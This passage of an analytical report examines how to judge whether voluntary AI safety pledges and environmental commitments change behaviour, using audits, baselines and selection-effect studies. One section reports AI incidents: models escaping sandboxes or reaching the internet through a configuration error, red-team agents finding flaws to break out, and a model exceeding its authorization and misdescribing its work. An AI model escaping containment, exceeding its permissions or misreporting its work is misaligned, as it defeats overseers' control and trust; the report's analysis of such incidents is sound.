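The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Random assignment would probably do less without repeat measurements, since a plant could still bribe its auditor. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but warn that these numbers rely on strong assumptions.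 The two-year experiment may also have been too short for collusion between the colleges and auditors to develop.

### Auditors for AI companies

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. An AI company that chooses and pays its reviewer would therefore be following normal practice, but in Gujarat that practice produced unreliable audits. The same concern applies to the external auditors in the 2026 White House accord.

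A government or an industry body could copy much of the reform. It could collect fees from all the companies, assign each one a reviewer from a qualified pool, and pay a second team to repeat a random share of the tests without notice. Publishing how often the second team's results differed from the reviewers' would give reviewers a reason to be accurate.

Some parts of Gujarat's approach would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants, but two competent teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities could honestly disagree, because results depend on how skilfully they prompt the model. There are also few qualified AI evaluators, so there may not be many to assign at random. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, whereas accurate reports on a voluntary AI pledge might change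 nothing if nobody acted on them.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined that last problem in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

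Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can't replace enforcement. Their study is observational, so facilities that volunteered freely may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. Their findings are still a reason to look at how a company came to sign. There is good reason to suspect box-ticking when a company makes a pledge under threat, after a series of violations and with no regulator watching.

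### What companies do when a promise is costly

An assessor without access to a company's internal records can still look at what the company did when keeping a commitment meant delay or lost revenue. Suppose a company that takes its commitments seriously keeps them 98% of the time when that is easy and 80% of the time when it is hard, while a company that only ticks boxes keeps them 90% and 20% of the time. With these invented rates, one commitment kept when it was hard multiplies the odds that the company is serious by four (0.80 ÷ 0.20). Ten kept when it was easy multiply the odds by only about 2.3, even if each counts as independent evidence.

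OpenAI had several such moments in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped the sandbox meant to isolate it. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks.

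OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems and tightened its network restrictions. If so, the company used the pause for real security work, though it also made the decision to restart itself.

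OpenAI also dropped a model expected in October after internal tests revealed problems with safety and alignment, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

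These episodes are evidence that safety concerns sometimes affect OpenAI's decisions. The shelved model is the most informative case because the company acted on test results, which companies that only tick boxes tend to ignore. The delay was probably expensive, since OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers at the time.

They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI was keeping a commitment. Both training pauses followed an incident, and a company that had never signed anything would also have had good reasons to stop. Since the summer, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Further incidents could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. GPT-6.1 Astra also had commercial drawbacks, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work poorly.

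To credit a commitment, an assessor would want a document written before the incident that named the trigger and the required response, and internal messages showing that staff relied on it. The evidence would be stronger if the company stopped when it reached the trigger, before anything went wrong. The assessor should also look for times when pausing would have been expensive and the company carried on, because companies have more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that they rejected one.

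The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on when in October the earlier model would have come out. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

A quick replacement could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or that it became less strict as commercial pressure grew. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on safety and alignment, but it is the company's own account. The best evidence would be both models' results on the tests that led OpenAI to hold back the first one, the pass mark it used each time, and a repeat of the tests by an outside evaluator.

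## Estimating how much change a commitment demands

A company that carries out a promised practice may have been doing so before it made the promise. The third check is therefore to estimate the commitment's depth, or how much change it demands.

An assessor should make this estimate before looking at the adherence figures. Someone who already knows that 95% of companies kept a promise will be tempted to call it easy, or hard if only 10% did, and the estimate would then just repeat the adherence score. It is safer to use evidence from before the signing to record what the signatories were already doing, what they had planned, and the least they could do to keep the promise.

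### Four baselines

Suppose AI companies promise to have outside experts test all their major releases, and an assessor wants to know how much change the promise will demand two years later. The answer depends on what the assessor thinks the companies would have done without the promise. The table gives four ways to estimate that, with invented figures.

| Baseline | Releases tested without the promise | Depth of the promise |
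|---|---|---|
| Practice on the day of signing | 40% | 60 points |
| Earlier trend, continued for two years | 60% | 40 points |
| Similar companies that did not sign | 50% | 50 points |
| Modelled counterfactual | 70% | 30 points |

The easiest baseline to document is what a signatory was doing on the day it signed, but this often makes a promise look more demanding than it is, because it counts every later improvement as something the promise required. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, reject this baseline for air pollution treaties because countries might have cut emissions anyway, owing to greater environmental awareness, better technology or the collapse of Eastern European economies. The baseline also gives signatories and the government that secured the promise credit for plans that already existed. A company could even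 gain credit by delaying a planned testing programme until after it signed.

The signing-day baseline can also understate a commitment's depth. If competition would have led companies to cut their testing from 40% of releases to 20%, a promise to keep testing 40% has a depth of 20 percentage points, but the signing-day baseline gives a depth of zero.

The political scientist Oran Young suggests starting from the situation before an agreement and then examining how the agreement could have caused later changes. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) reply in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that, without a careful thought experiment, this before-and-after comparison has no control group.

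Continuing the earlier trend allows for progress that was already under way. But many AI safety practices have only a few years of history, so the baseline can depend heavily on the starting year. Suppose companies tested 10% of releases three years before signing, 35% one year before and 40% at signing. Testing grew by 10 points a year over the whole period but by only 5 in the last year, so the baseline two years after signing is 60% using the full period and 50% using the last year. The higher baseline makes the commitment look less demanding, so critics will prefer it and sponsors will prefer the lower one. The trend is also misleading if companies started testing early because they expected to be asked for a commitment, since the commitment then caused some of the earlier growth.

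Companies that did not sign are a useful baseline only if they resemble the signatories. If the signatories were already more careful, the non-signatories' 50% is too low a baseline, and the estimate overstates how much change the commitment demands. If the non-signatories copied the signatories, the baseline is too high and the estimate understates the change. Signatories will usually want an assessor to compare them with the least careful non-signatories, because that makes the commitment look more demanding.

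A modelled counterfactual can account for many influences at once, such as customers' demands and laws already on the way. But it is the hardest baseline for outsiders to check, and whoever commissions the model can influence the result through its assumptions. Helm and Sprinz tried to limit this problem by consulting people with different interests. For sulphur dioxide, teams in ten countries each interviewed at least one senior expert from government, one from an environmental group and one from academia. If the resulting estimate differed from that of a long-standing specialist on the treaties, Helm and Sprinz averaged the two.

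In the example, depth could range from 30 to 60 points. An assessor should report the whole range and explain which baseline seems most credible. If one baseline puts the depth near zero, it is worth finding out why before studying the commitment further.

### Cost, delay and lost revenue

A promise that demands real change usually costs money, so an assessor can check a depth estimate against a company's budget and release schedule. Suppose a company releases four models a year, and each earns $50 million a week more than the one it replaces. Writing a safety report for each model costs $1 million in staff time, or $4 million a year. Waiting two extra weeks for outside testers before each release costs $400 million a year in lost revenue. On these invented figures, the testing promise costs 100 times as much as the reporting promise, so an assessor who rated them equally deep should recheck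 the ratings.

The cost of a promise that applies only in an emergency is harder to estimate. Delaying a dangerous model for six months would cost the same company about $1.3 billion. If the chance of having to do this is 5% each year, the expected cost of the promise is only $65 million a year. A company may therefore sign at a fairly low expected cost, then be very strongly tempted to break the promise when it has to delay a model.

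Cost is only a rough check, because only the extra cost that the promise creates matters. A company may already spend heavily on testing because its customers insist on reliable products, so a promise to test would add nothing. A change in access permissions might cost almost nothing and still greatly reduce the number of employees who can copy model weights. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate costs when they lobby against a rule and to play them down when they talk to investors. Budgets and launch plans from before the signing are better evidence than these claims.

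### The Oslo–Potsdam score

Depth in percentage points is hard to compare across commitments, because some problems leave more room for improvement than others. Helm and Sprinz deal with this by dividing the change that an agreement caused by the largest change it could have caused. Their formula is known as the Oslo–Potsdam solution:

**score = (actual − no-regime) ÷ (collective optimum − no-regime)**

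"Actual" is what the parties did, "no-regime" is what they would have done without the agreement, and "collective optimum" is what they would have done under a perfect one. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything possible. Helm and Sprinz don't use a treaty's own target as the optimum, because a treaty with an undemanding target would then look very effective as soon as its parties met that target.

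The optimum is calculated with a model of pollution that crosses borders. A country acting alone cuts emissions until the cost of a further cut equals the damage that cut would prevent at home. Under a perfect agreement, each country would also count the damage its cuts prevent abroad, so most countries would cut more.

Sulphur dioxide emissions in 25 European countries fell by 49% between 1980 and 1993. The experts thought emissions would have fallen by 41% without the regime, and the modelled optimum was a 62% cut. The score is therefore (49 − 41) ÷ (62 − 41), or about 0.38 (Helm and Sprinz report 0.39, probably because they used unrounded figures). An assessor who used 1980 emissions as the baseline would have credited the regime with all 49 percentage points of the cut instead of eight.

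The formula can measure depth if the promised level replaces the actual one. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. In 19 of the 25 countries, not all of which signed, the experts thought emissions would have fallen by at least 30% without any regime. The protocol's text therefore required no extra change for most of the region. But the experts were judging in hindsight. Negotiators in 1985 could hardly have counted on the collapse of Eastern European economies, so the promise may have looked more demanding at the time.

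A high score can also come from a small change. The regime cut Danish emissions by an extra 5 points and British emissions by an extra 6, yet Denmark scored 0.55 and the United Kingdom 0.14, because Denmark had only 9 points of possible improvement and the United Kingdom had 42. An error of one point in the actual cut would therefore move Denmark's score by 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the United Kingdom.

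AI pledges could produce the same pattern. If the optimum is to test every release, a pledge that raises testing from 90% to 95% of releases scores 0.50. A pledge that raises the share of sites guarding their model weights from 20% to 50% scores only 0.38, even though the increase is six times as large in percentage points. An assessor should report that increase next to the score.

### How the baseline changes the Paris score

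The same approach can work for pledges that have not yet produced results. *Participation, ambition and compliance* (Tørstad 2020) used an effectiveness formula to assess the ambition of the Paris Agreement and found an important improvement on business as usual. Separately, it used interviews with 21 climate negotiators and observers to assess the prospects for compliance, which it rated as moderately positive.

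A calculation with temperatures shows how far such a result can depend on the baseline. Brandt and Svendsen (2023), in *Can we provide appropriate tools to measure the effectiveness of climate agreements?*, put warming by 2100 at 2.7°C on current emission trends, and the agreement's most ambitious goal is 1.5°C. Suppose that without the agreement, warming would have reached 3.6°C. The score is then

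**(3.6 − 2.7) ÷ (3.6 − 1.5) = 0.9 ÷ 2.1 = 0.43**

Each subtraction is reversed because less warming is better, but this doesn't affect the result. The 3.6°C figure is an assumption that nobody can check by observation, and the table shows what happens if it is wrong.

| Assumed warming without the agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.7°C | 0 |
| 3.0°C | 0.20 |
| 3.6°C | 0.43 |
| 4.2°C | 0.56 |

Lowering the baseline by 0.6°C cuts the score by more than half, while raising the baseline by the same amount adds only 0.13. Anyone who wants the agreement to look successful therefore has a reason to assume that the world would have been much hotter without it. Changing the optimum to 2°C would also raise the original score from 0.43 to 0.56.

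The baseline can also change over time, so a depth estimate needs a date. Brandt and Svendsen show that an agreement's score can fall while emissions are falling, because new technology or changing preferences may reduce the emissions that countries would have produced without it. Suppose the no-agreement level falls from 100 units to 60, actual emissions fall from 70 to 50, and the optimum stays at zero. The score then drops from 0.30 to 0.17. Similarly, if insurers began to require outside testing of AI models, a promise to arrange such tests would demand less every year, even as testing became more common.

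### Young's criticism and the reply

In 2001, Young criticized the Oslo–Potsdam approach, including the theory behind its no-regime estimate, which assumes that each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. He argued that this assumption leaves no room for cooperation outside the agreement, so the estimate is a worst case that exaggerates what the agreement achieved. The theory also neglects economic, demographic and technological forces, and in some situations more than one outcome fits its assumption.

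Young also called the collective optimum an "essentially contested concept", since people disagree about what the best outcome is. The score excludes side effects and fairness, so a regime that did more harm than good could score well.

Sprinz and Underdal, who had both helped to develop the approach, replied to Young in a paper with Hovi. They agree with Young that several outcomes are possible without a regime and that the theory omits relevant forces, but they add that every theory in political science omits something and that Young offers no better one. They deny that the published estimates were a worst case, because the experts who supplied them knew how much countries had already been cooperating. Anyone who dislikes the collective optimum can use another standard in the same formula.

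They also argue that an analyst with a poor baseline can still tell whether a rule change made a regime more effective, as long as the estimates of what would have happened without the regime are wrong by about the same amount before and after the change.

That is a reasonable defence when an analyst follows one regime over a short period. It is much weaker when an analyst judges a single AI accord or compares a testing pledge with a security pledge, because there may be nothing to cancel out the error. In the sulphur example, if emissions would have fallen by 46% without the regime instead of 41%, the score drops from 0.38 to 0.19. If they would have fallen by only 36%, it rises to 0.50. Both scores assume that the optimum stays the same, but in Helm and Sprinz's model it would also change, because they derive it from the no-regime estimate.

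Helm and Sprinz also tested a different assumption about how damage rises with pollution, which moved the optimum from 62% to 76% and cut the score to 0.24. But the sensitivity figure they publish for each country covers only errors in the actual emissions cut, the easiest of the three quantities to measure. Hovi and colleagues say analysts can calculate similar figures for the other two, the optimum and the no-regime estimate. For AI commitments, the figure for the no-regime estimate is the most important, because that estimate will usually be the least certain.

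### What safety frameworks promise

An assessor can start with the text of AI companies' safety frameworks. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

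Between 63% and 75% of the 16 original signatories had kept their promise in Seoul to publish a framework by the time of the study. Ten of them are among the 12 companies, and Stelling and colleagues name four others that had not published one. They don't mention the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, so the share is a range. Cohere kept the promise with a framework that scored 8%.

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low score does not mean a company is worse than its industry. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the strongest provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. The gap is widest for risk governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75% and the median is 20%.

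These figures are good evidence that companies could promise more, since at least one company has already written each provision. They are weaker evidence that a single company could meet all of them, because a provision that is easy for a large cloud provider may be hard for a small developer.

Many low scores come from wording that leaves the decision to the company. Under its framework, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Because "may" permits a shutdown without requiring one, the company can keep the system running and still comply. The depth of a promise depends on the least a company must do to satisfy it, and this one requires no change. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording can be pragmatic when the technology is uncertain, but they score it lower than a firm commitment because outsiders cannot tell in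 advance what the company will do.

Some frameworks also define acceptable risk by comparison with competitors. In the May 2025 version of its framework, which the study used, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Meta's promise to stop development covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

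A clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor does so can make sense for one company. But if every company has such a clause, once one developer weakens its safeguards, all the others can follow while fully adhering to their frameworks. An assessor should therefore make two estimates of how much change a commitment demands, one assuming that competitors keep their safeguards and one assuming that a competitor weakens them.

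Stelling and colleagues measure what companies promise, but note that practice may differ. Their scores could be too low for a company with strong internal controls and a short framework, and too high for one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, even though its framework promised to share evaluation results. A draft of that framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, released in August, left them out.

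The criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model will reach it in time. The researchers' independence is also a small concern, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The study's larger limitation for estimating depth is that it has no baseline. In climate policy, *Measuring compliance* (Kornek, 2026) distinguishes the ambition gap, which is how far countries' pledges fall short of the global goal, from the implementation gap, which is how far their actions fall short of their pledges. The SaferAI scores resemble a measure of the ambition gap. Depth differs from both gaps because it compares a pledge with what the signatory would have done without it.

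Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft, with 74%, because its framework describes its security in nearly three pages of detail. Part of that security is a key-management service from Amazon's own cloud business, which it already had commercial reasons to run well. The promise may therefore require little change from Amazon, even if it is valuable to the public. A company with weak security would have got the same score for the same promise, but would have had to change much more to keep it.

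### Weighting promises by depth

The White House scores also don't account for depth, so an item that every company already met counts as much as one that required a new programme. One remedy is to weight each item by its depth.

The table does this for six of the 30 items that Wang and colleagues scored. It leaves out Palantir, which got its marks for model-weight security by default. The table's weights are invented, and a real assessment would take them from baselines like those above.

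| Item | Companies that met it | Depth weight |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 15 of 15 | 1 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 15 of 15 | 1 |
| Arrange outside adversarial testing | 8 of 15 | 2 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 of 15 | 2 |
| Limit access to model weights | 3 of 15 | 6 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | 1 of 15 | 8 |

With equal weights, the 15 companies met 47 of 90 possible items, or 52%. With the depth weights, they earned 82 of 300 possible points, or 27%. The companies' conduct is the same in both calculations, but the two items that every company met count for much less in the second.

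The ranking also changes. The next table shows the six companies with the highest overall scores in the study under four sets of weights. In the flatter set, the last two weights are 3 and 4 instead of 6 and 8. In the swapped set, limiting access gets 8 and the insider-threat programme gets 6.

| Company | Equal weights | Depth weights | Flatter weights | Last two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
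| OpenAI | 83% | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| Google | 83% | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 40% | 38% | 50% |
| Meta | 67% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Amazon | 50% | 20% | 31% | 20% |

The depth weights move Microsoft ahead of Meta, because Microsoft showed that it limits access to its model weights, while Meta arranged outside testing and reported its safety evaluations. Microsoft stays ahead only if limiting access has a larger weight than Meta's two items combined, so the flatter weights reverse the order. Anthropic comes first under the depth weights only because its insider-threat programme has a larger weight than the access limits at OpenAI and Google. That difference in weight is a guess, so it isn't enough to justify naming a winner.

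Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. OpenAI and Google each met every item that Meta met and one more, and Meta met every item that Amazon met and one more. No set of positive weights can therefore put Amazon ahead of Meta, or Meta ahead of OpenAI or Google. These comparisons are a good place for an assessor to start, because they hold even when people disagree about depth. The fall in the overall rate is also fairly robust, since the 15 companies' total is 35% with the flatter weights and 29% with the swapped ones. The rate would not fall if the assessor gave the largest weights to the items that most companies met.

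Giving more weight to items that fewer companies met would be circular, because the assessor would be using adherence to estimate depth and then using depth to interpret adherence. It would also confuse demanding promises with those that companies keep without saying so, since the easy items here are also public and companies may not disclose their security measures. If ten of the 15 companies had run insider-threat programmes for years but only one had disclosed its programme, the promise would be fairly shallow, yet weights based on rarity would treat it as the deepest on the list. The weighted score would then mostly reward Anthropic for being open.

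The reporting items partly avoid this problem, because a company can't meet them in secret. Of the 16 companies, 15 reported uses for which their models were unsuitable, but only five reported safety evaluations. Hidden compliance can't explain that difference, so reporting safety evaluations probably did demand more of the companies. For security promises, the same data can't distinguish difficulty from secrecy. An assessor would need evidence from inside the companies, such as security budgets and access rules from before they signed.

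## Separating the effect of a commitment from the choice to join

The fourth check is whether a commitment changed companies' behavior or attracted companies that already behaved that way. Suppose the companies that signed a security pledge have far stricter access rules than those that didn't. The pledge may have led signers to tighten their rules, or companies with strict rules may have been the most willing to sign. In the second case, the gap is a selection effect, a difference that existed before signing and that an assessor mistakes for the pledge's effect.

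Political scientists have debated in detail how to separate a commitment's effect from the choice to join, using a commitment about currency. A country that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) treaty agrees not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, so an importer, for example, can buy dollars to pay a foreign supplier. The country can't formally withdraw, and the IMF doesn't reward countries directly for accepting or punish them for refusing.

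Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of country-years (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for other countries. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, and still found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She argued that governments that had signed would damage their reputation with investors by going back on their word.

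### Countries that changed before they signed

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to examine what signatories did before signing. The share of them with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, dropping from 70% to 31%. After allowing for economic conditions, she found no statistical difference between countries within four years of signing and countries that had already signed.

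The IMF's procedure helps explain this. Its staff first pressed a member to drop its restrictions and usually urged it to sign only afterwards. Low restrictions were therefore partly a condition of joining.

Von Stein also tried to correct for reasons for signing that don't appear in the data, such as a new government's conversion to free-market policies. In her model, a country signs if *wγ* + *μ* > 0 and restricts payments if *xβ* + *ε* > 0, where *w* and *x* are measured conditions, *γ* and *β* are their weights, and *μ* and *ε* represent all unmeasured factors. She estimated the second equation separately for signatories and for other countries.

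If *μ* and *ε* are unrelated, an ordinary regression correctly estimates the treaty's effect. If the hidden factors that make a country likely to sign also make it unlikely to restrict payments, the estimate wrongly includes their effect. Von Stein estimated the correlation between *μ* and *ε* at −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for other countries, though the second figure could be due to chance.

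With the correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them. The effect had practically vanished by the second year, for which the conventional model had estimated 23 points. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries. On this view, investors can still learn something useful from a country's signing, because a government that isn't committed to open payments would find it too burdensome to qualify. Membership of a demanding AI pledge could likewise be a sign that a company is careful, even if joining didn't make it more careful.

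### Three ways to make the comparison fairer

An assessor is likely to come across three other methods that are easier to follow than Von Stein's correction. One invented example can illustrate all three, in which 10 of 20 companies sign a pledge to have outsiders test their models.

| Companies | Releases tested before the pledge | Releases tested after the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 signatories with large safety teams | 68% | 80% |
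| 2 signatories with small safety teams | 28% | 40% |
| 2 non-signatories with large safety teams | 68% | 70% |
| 8 non-signatories with small safety teams | 28% | 30% |

After the pledge, signatories test 72% of their releases on average and non-signatories test 38%. The gap is 34 points, but the pledge's true effect in this example is only 10 points. Most of the gap arises because companies with large safety teams test more and were also more likely to sign.

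**Matching** compares each signatory with similar companies that didn't sign. The gap is 10 points both among companies with large teams (80 − 70) and among those with small teams (40 − 30). Matching works only if the assessor has matched on everything that affects both signing and testing. If the signatories also had more cautious chief executives, the 10 points would include the effect of that caution.

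**Difference-in-differences** compares the change among signatories with the change among non-signatories. Signatories rose 12 points, from 60% to 72%, while the others rose two points, from 36% to 38%, so the estimated effect of the pledge is ten points. Any fixed gap between the groups cancels out, even if nobody measured its cause, but the assessor has to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. That assumption fails if companies signed because they were about to expand their testing anyway.

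**Instrumental variables** rely on something that pushed some companies to sign but had no other connection with their testing. Suppose the government had room for only ten of 20 companies at its launch event and chose them by lottery. Seven of the invited companies signed, compared with three of the other ten. The invited companies now test 57% of their releases and the others 53%. The invitation raised the signing rate by 40 points and the testing rate by four, so the effect of signing on companies that signed because they were invited is 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points. This assumes that the invitation affected testing only through signing, which would be false if officials at the event also persuaded guests to hire testers.

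### Screening and constraining at once

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) used matching in their reply to von Stein, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that Article VIII screens countries but argue that it can also constrain them. A government may sign sincerely, then face a crisis that tempts it to restrict payments, and its commitment could keep it from doing so. Simmons and Hopkins also count reforms that a government makes to prepare for signing as an effect of the treaty, whereas von Stein treats them mainly as evidence of selection.

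They then tested how much of the drop from 27 points to 13 came from selection. The table shows their replication of von Stein's model with and without its correction for hidden factors.

| Years since the last restriction | Effect without the correction | Effect with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 points | 9.8 points |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

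The correction removes only about four points in the first two rows. Most of the drop came from other choices, especially how von Stein accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions. The effect fades by the third row even without the correction, so the fading is not evidence of selection. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in the signing equation identified every country that had already signed, which left the equation with no valid solution. The model estimated a chance of signing above 99.9999% for 1,232 observations.

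For their own estimate, they observed 66 signatories over six years each and looked for matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country hadn't signed. Most of these periods were unusable because the estimated chance of signing averaged only 2%, compared with 43% for the signatories. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. They matched mainly on earlier restrictions and on the estimated chance of signing, which drew on signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the matched non-signatories, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

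That interval is wide, and the estimate has a weakness that matching can't remove. In the first matched dataset, 66% of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed. The IMF generally didn't let a country sign while it had them. A government that decided to open its economy that year would therefore have dropped its restrictions and signed at about the same time, and the method would count the whole change as an effect of the treaty.

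The dispute leaves the size of the effect unsettled, and the effect may also vary with who is in power. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Warren later applied matching to Article VIII in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009) and found that the effect of signing depended on whether the government's political orientation had shifted since it signed.

### Targets that British factories nearly always met

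A British energy programme allows a better comparison, because an administrative rule kept many factories from joining. In April 2001 the UK introduced the Climate Change Levy, an energy tax that added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Factories in certain industries could cut the tax by 80% by joining a voluntary Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions.

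According to official figures, the agreements were a great success. The share of participants that complied rose from 88% in the first two-year period to 98% in the second and 99% in the third. In 2002 the participating industries reported saving 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, compared with a target of 2.5 million for 2010.

*The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) gives several reasons to doubt that the targets required much. More than two-thirds of the industries chose a baseline year before 2000, in some cases as early as 1990, so they could count savings from before the agreements existed. A steep decline in steel production accounted for 2.6 million of the 4.5 million tonnes. A participant that missed its target could keep the tax discount if its industry as a whole met its target, and about 250 participants did so in 2004.

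Martin and colleagues compared factories that paid the full tax with those in agreements. Participants were on average older, larger and more energy-intensive, and a factory that expected its energy use to fall had more reason to join. The researchers therefore used eligibility as an instrument for participation. Only factories with processes covered by older pollution rules could join, and that coverage corresponded only loosely to energy use. For example, making glass containers qualified but recycling them did not, although both use a lot of energy.

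They combined this with difference-in-differences, using surveys that covered 6,886 plants for spending and output and 1,079 for fuel use. Eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the tax, which supports the comparison but can't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without the tax.

Plants that paid the full tax cut their electricity use by an estimated 22.6% relative to plants in agreements. Without the instrument, the estimate was 3.3% and could easily have been due to chance. The 95% interval for the 22.6% estimate runs from roughly 1% to 44%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The estimated cut in carbon emissions was 8.4%, but it was not statistically significant. Plants that paid the full tax showed no significant loss of jobs or revenue.

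These figures compare the agreements with the full tax, so they don't show that the agreements achieved nothing. Earlier studies, which Martin and colleagues review, reached different conclusions about whether the agreements had an effect. Cambridge Econometrics concluded from simulations that industry would have met the targets without them. Paul Ekins and Ben Etheridge thought the agreements had made managers aware of cheap ways to save energy, and that the package cut carbon by more than the full tax alone would have. But the government could not have learned from the official compliance rate that plants in the agreements were using more electricity than they would have under the full tax.

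### American programmes with and without outside checks

Voluntary programmes for American polluters have had mixed results. The chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal gas leak in India killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but for more than a decade the programme had no compulsory outside certification or serious penalties.

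In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 and found that members cut their pollution more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to correct for the choice to join. Members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

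The same two economists found a large benefit when they studied accidents instead of pollution. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) reports that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. An assessor who looked at only one of these outcomes would have been wrong about the other.

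In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies, through its voluntary 33/50 programme, to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Industry reached the 50% goal a year early. But the baseline was set three years before the programme began, so the total included reductions that the programme couldn't have caused.

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied 123 chemical companies. After correcting for companies' choice to join, they estimated that joining had reduced releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993. In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two of the program's 17 chemicals, which damaged the ozone layer and which the law was already forcing companies to phase out. Without those two, the reduction disappeared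 in several industries, including chemicals.

The evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Outside auditors must certify that a facility has the required management system, but the standard doesn't limit pollution. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones spent less time in breach of clean air rules, even after a correction for the kind of facility that seeks certification. Their companion paper, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also reduced their toxic emissions faster.

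One obvious difference between ISO 14001 and the early Responsible Care programme is that ISO 14001 had outside certification. We can't conclude from so few programmes that certification caused the better result, because they also differed in their requirements and the members they attracted. Accidents fell under Responsible Care, which suggests that a programme can work without certification when members have their own reasons to prevent the harm.

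### What 224 studies of treaties found

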